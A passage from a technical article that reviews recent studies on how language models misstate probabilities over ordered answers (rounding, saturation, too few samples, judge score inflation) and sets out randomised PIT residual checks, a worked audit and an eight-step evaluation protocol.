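| Software reviews | 1.609 | 2.093 | 0.792 | 0.718 | 0.663 |
| Transcripts | 1.946 | 5.806 | 1.682 | 1.330 | 1.172 |

On three of the four data sets, the model's uncorrected probabilities were worse than giving every answer the same probability, even though its top answer was usually right on the reviews. Temperature scaling achieved about 75% to 95% of the improvement that CORDIAL made with the same 20 labels, so the main fault was overconfidence.

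The loss of 5.806 for the transcripts depends partly on an arbitrary choice. The researchers raised every probability below 0.0001 to that value, so no single outcome could have a loss above 9.21. If the loss was close to zero when the top answer was correct, it must have averaged about 8.5 for the other 68%. Many outcomes must therefore have had probabilities at or near 0.0001, and a lower minimum would have made the overall loss larger.

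Among reviews with the same top answer, the actual ratings also tended to be higher than that answer. On the transcripts, the labels tended to be closer to neutral than the top answer. Using the labelled texts as examples in the prompt did not solve the problem. It gave accuracy similar to CORDIAL's, but the log loss was 2.3 to 3.3 times as high.

### Judges, clinical scores and the order of options

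Many ordinal answers come from "judge" models that rate texts in place of human assessors. These models often rate too high, the opposite of the error on the Amazon reviews. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) compared model and human ratings of passages' relevance and found that the models overrated passages much more often than they underrated them. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), ratings of chatbot responses bunched near the top of the scale, and at least one in five differed from the rating that the same judge gave most often.

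Newer judges still misuse the scale. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, tested four models, including GPT-5 and Kimi K3, on five data sets with five-point human ratings. Of 17 correction methods, 14 improved on the raw scores by a statistically significant amount. The median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction, so the methods mainly changed how the judges used the scale, not how they ranked the items. The best method matched the overall distribution of the model's scores to that of the human scores. This is a form of marginal calibration, so it can leave large errors on individual items.

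Another reported fault is central-tendency bias, the avoidance of extreme scores. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, asked models to score 597 clock drawings from 0 to 5, as in a common screening test for cognitive impairment. GPT-5 gave the correct score to 35% of the drawings that deserved a 0 and 22% of those that deserved a 5. Showing it 30 scored examples raised these figures to 41% and 52%.

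These percentages group the drawings by their true score, so they do not by themselves show miscalibration. Grouping by the stated score gives a different result. GPT-5 gave a 5 to 22 drawings that deserved it and to 26 that deserved a 4, so more than half of its fives were too high, even though it gave too few fives overall. The sample had about 100 drawings at each score, so the proportions would differ among ordinary patients.

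The order of the options can also change a model's answers. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had ten models classify 200 sentences from film reviews on a five-level scale from "very negative" to "very positive". When they reversed the numbering so that 1 meant "very positive", between 8.5% and 19.5% of each model's answers changed in meaning. With random sampling, four of the models showed no clear effect beyond the variation between repeated runs. An evaluator who averages the probabilities from both orders should check the calibration of the average, which may differ from that of either order.

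None of these studies used randomised PIT residuals. Two searches of the preprint archive arXiv found no study that applied them to a language model's probabilities over ordered answers, although one may have appeared elsewhere. The nearest published use is in weather forecasting, where Wang, Tzeng and colleagues (2026) used a version of the residual to correct precipitation forecasts that consist only of random samples (*Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators*). Their version also suits language models when an evaluator can sample the answers but cannot see the probabilities.

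### Verbalised probabilities: round numbers and zeros

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer test questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Between 88.7% and 96.5% of the confidences were multiples of 5, and each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. On an unusual scale, from 0 to 73, the models rounded less, but at least 71% of the numbers were still multiples of 5.

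The percentages a model gives for dividing an investment portfolio are a closer parallel to a stated distribution. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that 89–97% of the percentages from the GPT-5.4 family were multiples of 5. The share fell to 63–69% when the models had to search the web first.

Rounded probabilities can still be calibrated. A stated 5% might cover cases whose true probabilities range from 2.5% to 7.5%, and if these average 5%, the stated figure is right for the group. But a stated zero covers true probabilities from 0 to 2.5%, which average zero only if all of them are zero. Suppose a model gives zero to two of five categories on every question, and each of these has a true probability of 1%. Over 200 questions, there is a 98% chance that at least one outcome will fall in a category the model gave zero.

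Long lists of options make zeros much more common. When Huang and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for a distribution over 300 airports, a single reply gave a nonzero probability to only 15 to 19 of them. An ordinal scale with five categories is easier to cover, but a model that gives 100% to one category still gives zero to the others. In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68.4% of its answers, and only 79% of those were correct.

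The wording of the request can reduce the share of answers at the ends of the scale. When Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked for five probability estimates with weights instead of a single estimate, this share fell in all 15 configurations tested, by between 6.5 and 39.1 percentage points. The questions had no known correct probabilities, so this does not show that the answers became better calibrated.

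In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang and colleagues found that asking models for a full distribution improved calibration on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1's expected calibration error was 0.263 when it gave only a confidence in its answer and 0.136 when it gave a distribution that had to sum to 1. Without the instruction about the sum, the error was 0.223, but it fell to 0.109 when the researchers rescaled the numbers. The options had no natural order, and expected calibration error uses only the top answer's probability, so the probabilities of the other options could still be wrong.

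### Token probabilities: saturation

Token probabilities do not cluster at round numbers. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compared all three routes for Qwen3-32B on four data sets, one of which used the five-level film-review scale. The five most common confidence values accounted for 92% of the verbalised confidences, 100% of those based on four sampled answers, and 0% of those based on token probabilities. With token probabilities, F(Y) is therefore close enough to continuous for the double PIT.

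The main problem with token probabilities is saturation, where nearly all the probability is on one category. When that category occurs, the residual is almost entirely random. The useful evidence comes from how often the other categories occur and whether they are above or below the most probable one.

Reasoning before answering can make saturation worse. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that judges often gave sharper distributions after writing out their reasoning. One likely explanation is that the reasoning already commits the model to an answer. If 70% of a model's lines of reasoning end in "four stars" and 30% in "five stars", the token probabilities after any one of them may put close to 100% on a single rating. Averaging these probabilities over many runs would give about 70% for four stars and 30% for five. The evaluator therefore has to decide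 whether the forecast is the distribution from one run or the average over several.

Another obstacle is that some commercial services return only a limited number of token probabilities and others return none, as Merdjanovska and colleagues note. If a category is missing from the returned list, its probability is unknown but not zero. Where token probabilities are available, they can also refine verbalised numbers. Merdjanovska and colleagues averaged over the digits the model could have written, weighting each by its token probability, which increased the number of distinct confidence values from at most 12 per data set to at least 630.

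### Sampled answers: too few to estimate small probabilities

Counting a few sampled answers gives a poor estimate of small probabilities. A category with probability 0.10 is absent from five samples with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. The check can therefore fail even if the model samples from the right distribution.

Suppose the true probabilities are 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10, and the model draws five answers from this distribution for each question. In 28% of cases, the outcome is not among the five answers, so its estimated probability is zero. The residuals computed from the counts form a U shape, with 16% in each of the lowest and highest tenths of the interval. A U shape normally indicates overconfidence, and the counts are overconfident as forecasts, but the model samples from the correct distribution. With 20 answers per question, the share of outcomes with an estimated probability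 of zero falls to 2.9%.

The remedy is to use the outcome's rank among the samples and break ties at random. Let m be the number of samples, L the number below the outcome and T the number equal to it. The formula that Wang, Tzeng and colleagues use for the residual is

Z = [L + U(T + 1)] / (m + 1),

where U is a random number, uniform between 0 and 1. If the samples are 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5 and the outcome is 4, then L = 2 and T = 2, so Z is a random point between 2/6 and 5/6. If the outcome is 1, Z lies between 0 and 1/6, whereas the counts would put it at exactly 0.

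Suppose the outcome and the five samples are independent draws from the same distribution. Nothing distinguishes the outcome from the samples, so with random tie-breaking it is equally likely to take each of the six positions in the sorted list. Z is in effect a random point in the sixth of the interval that corresponds to that position, so it is exactly uniform. Wang, Tzeng and colleagues state the exact result for continuous outcomes, but random tie-breaking extends it to ordinal ones.

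With five samples, an outcome can fall in only six positions, so a histogram with more than six bars adds no information. Nine samples give ten positions, which match the usual ten bars, and 19 samples allow 20 bars. Pearson's statistic can test whether outcomes fall equally often in each position.

The samples must be independent, so repeated replies from a cache cannot be used, nor can five answers that the model writes in one reply. The temperature also matters, because values below 1 make likely answers even more likely. At a temperature of 0.7, a model with token probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 would sample the categories with probabilities of about 0.07, 0.18, 0.50, 0.18 and 0.07, and the ranks would then be used to test this narrower distribution.

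Kambhatla and colleagues sampled at that temperature. Their sampled distributions averaged 64.0 on a scale where 100 means a perfect match with the human shares, while the verbalised ones averaged 80.1. The small number of samples and the low temperature probably both contributed to the gap.

The three routes call for different precautions.

| Route | Usual problem | Effect on the residuals | Precaution |
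|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised | Round numbers and zeros | Some outcomes have a stretch of no width | Count zero-probability outcomes separately |
| Token probabilities | Saturation | Correct top answers give nearly random residuals | Count outcomes above and below the top answer |
| Sampled | Few answers per question | A false U shape | Use the outcome's rank among the samples |

### A worked audit

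This invented example has the high confidence and upward errors that Wang and colleagues found on Amazon reviews. A model gives every question the same distribution, in which category 3 is the most likely answer.

| Category | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.94 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| True probability | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Stretch | 0–0.015 | 0.015–0.03 | 0.03–0.97 | 0.97–0.985 | 0.985–1 |
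| Density of the residuals | 1.33 | 2.00 | 0.745 | 13.3 | 3.33 |

A histogram with ten equal bars combines several of these stretches. The first bar contains all outcomes in categories 1 and 2, plus the part of category 3 between 0.03 and 0.10:

0.02 + 0.03 + 0.07 × 0.745 = 0.102.

Each of the next eight bars lies entirely within category 3 and contains 0.0745 of the residuals. The last bar contains the rest of category 3 and all of categories 4 and 5:

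0.07 × 0.745 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.302.

If the probabilities were right, each of the ten bars would contain a tenth of the residuals, or about 20 for 200 questions. With the model's actual probabilities, one would expect about 20 in the first bar, 15 in each of the next eight and 60 in the last.

The low middle shows overconfidence in the top answer, category 3, which occurs 70% of the time instead of the stated 94%. The tall last bar shows that most misses lie above category 3, where outcomes have a total stated probability of 3% but occur 25% of the time. Outcomes below category 3 also occur more often than stated, 5% of the time instead of 3%, but the first bar is almost at its expected height because a shortage of category 3 outcomes in that bar offsets most of the excess.

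Comparison with simpler errors supports this reading. If the true probabilities were 0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.10 and 0.05, the model would be equally overconfident but have no directional error, and the first and last bars would each contain 0.202. If they were 0, 0, 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, every miss would be upward, and the first bar would contain 0.056, less than its neighbours.

Ten bars cannot show whether the outcomes were one or two categories too high, because categories 4 and 5 both fall in the last bar. They are separate on the normal scale, where category 4 lies between 1.88 and 2.17 and category 5 lies above 2.17. A simpler method is to count the outcomes above, at and below the top answer and compare the counts with the stated probabilities, which also works when the top answer varies between questions.

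An evaluator can detect errors this large with few questions. Suppose the evaluator asks 20 questions and rejects calibration if at least three outcomes lie above the top answer. A calibrated model would fail this test 2% of the time, and the model in the example would fail 91% of the time.

If the probabilities were hidden, the check would be only slightly weaker here using five sampled answers per question. The rank-based residual would fall in the highest sixth of the interval 33% of the time, compared with 35% for the residual based on the stated probabilities and 17% if the model were calibrated.

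When the top answer varies between questions, opposite errors can also look like overconfidence. On the CMU-MOSEI transcripts, the labels were closer to neutral than the model's answers, so outcomes would tend to be higher than predicted after a negative top answer and lower than predicted after a positive one. If the evaluator pools all the questions, the residuals would form a U shape, as they would for an overconfident model. Grouping the questions by top answer would show the two errors separately.

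### Questions seen in training

If a model has memorised the answers to some test questions, the check no longer measures its calibration on new ones. Suppose the model in the audit has seen 40% of the questions and always puts its 94% on the right answer for those. Its top answer would be right 82% of the time, and the last bar would shrink from 0.302 to 0.211. The model would appear much better calibrated, although its probabilities for new questions had not improved.

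*CORDIAL* used public data sets, and Wang and colleagues do not report checking whether the models had seen them in training. Memorised ratings would have made the models look more accurate than they are on new texts. Memorisation cannot explain the models' overconfidence, which would probably be greater without it.

The safest outcomes to test on are those that did not exist when the model's training ended, such as new reviews or the results of later events. The model must also be unable to look up the answers, so an evaluator should switch off web search or ask the questions before the outcomes are known. An evaluator who has to rely mostly on older questions can check whether their residuals differ from those for questions from after training ended, though the two sets may also differ in difficulty.

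### Disputed labels

The check is very sensitive to label errors when forecasts are confident. Suppose the stated probabilities of 0.015, 0.015, 0.94, 0.015 and 0.015 are exactly right, but annotators replace 5% of the labels with a category chosen at random. Each of the four unlikely categories then appears 2.4% of the time instead of 1.5%, so its part of the unit interval has 62% too many residuals, and the calibrated model looks overconfident.

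Annotators should recheck all the labels or a random sample, without seeing the model's probabilities. Rechecking only the labels to which the model gave low probabilities would correct the errors that count against the model and leave those that favour it, which would bias the result towards calibration. If reasonable people still disagree about an item, annotators should keep it, because the disagreement is part of what the model has to predict and dropping the item would make the remaining questions artificially easy.

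The label may also be an average instead of one person's answer. The CMU-MOSEI labels in *CORDIAL* are average sentiment ratings, rounded to whole numbers. Averages vary less than individual ratings. Suppose raters choose −1, 0 and 1 with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The rounded average of three independent ratings is 0 in 78% of cases, −1 in 11% and 1 in 11%. A model that stated the individual probabilities exactly would have a hump-shaped histogram and look underconfident. The prompt should therefore make clear whether the model should predict one person's rating or the average.

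### Several human ratings per item

*Human-Residual Steering* (2026) notes that the share of annotators who chose a category may differ from the share of the wider population who would choose it. With three ratings per item, a category that 10% of people would choose is missing 73% of the time.

Picking one rating at random per item wastes data. An alternative is to compute the non-randomised curve I(z) for every rating and average the curves within each item, so that each item counts as one observation however many people rated it. Treating the ratings as separate observations would be safe only if the model gave the right distribution for every item. Auto-calibration requires only that the model be right on average among items with the same stated distribution, so ratings of the same item can still be correlated.

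Raters also differ in how they use the scale. The differences between some raters were large in *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024), where three people from a pool of 24 rated each of 250 artificial dialogues from 1 to 4. The researchers trained a small neural network to convert a language model's probabilities into a separate distribution for each rater. To check such forecasts, one would pair each rating with the distribution for the person who gave it. Without information about who the rater is, a model can only be expected to predict the pool as a whole.

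### A protocol

An evaluator can carry out the check in eight steps.

1. **Choose the questions and define the outcome.** Decide which population the results should describe, and record which questions share an author or document. In *CORDIAL*, the test reviews came from people with a single review each, which limits dependence, but the 4,653 test transcripts came from only 675 videos. One of the data sets that Subasic and colleagues used has 16 summaries of each of 100 articles, so it is much smaller than its 1,600 summaries suggest.
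2. **Fix the whole procedure for obtaining probabilities.** This includes the model version, prompt, order of options, temperature and number of samples, and whether the model reasons first. Decide in advance how to treat invalid replies, totals other than 1 and probabilities of zero.
3. **Plan the analysis.** Choose the groups, the test and the smallest error worth finding. Run a small pilot to see what distributions the model gives, then simulate how many questions the test needs. The pilot questions should not be part of the final test.
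4. **Collect the forecasts.** Save the raw replies before linking them to the outcomes. Ask some of the questions again with the options reversed, and convert the probabilities back to the original order before comparing them.
5. **Count the problems that a histogram can hide.** Report how many replies were invalid and how many outcomes had a stated probability of zero. Subasic and colleagues dropped up to 2% of replies because they contained no readable score. Dropping replies means that the results apply only to questions the model answered properly.
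6. **Examine the residuals.** Plot the non-randomised histogram, or the ranks if the forecasts are samples. Compare each category's frequency with its average stated probability, and count outcomes above and below the top answer. Then repeat this within the planned groups.
7. **Run the planned tests.** Simulate outcomes from the stated distributions to obtain p-values, and allow for the number of groups and for questions that share a document. For samples, test the ranks directly.
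8. **Report the size of the errors.** Give intervals for them, along with the p-values, the power of the tests, the number of questions and documents, and any random seed. Include a proper score such as the ranked probability score or log loss, since a calibrated model can still be uninformative.

If the probabilities fail, the evaluator can correct them using separate labelled questions, then repeat steps 5 to 8 on questions not used for the correction. A lower log loss is not enough to show that the correction has worked. CORDIAL reduced the log loss on beauty reviews from 2.052 to 0.596 with 20 labels and to 0.541 with 200, so the correction with 20 labels had left some avoidable error. Residuals on new reviews could help show whether that error was in the location or the spread of the distributions.
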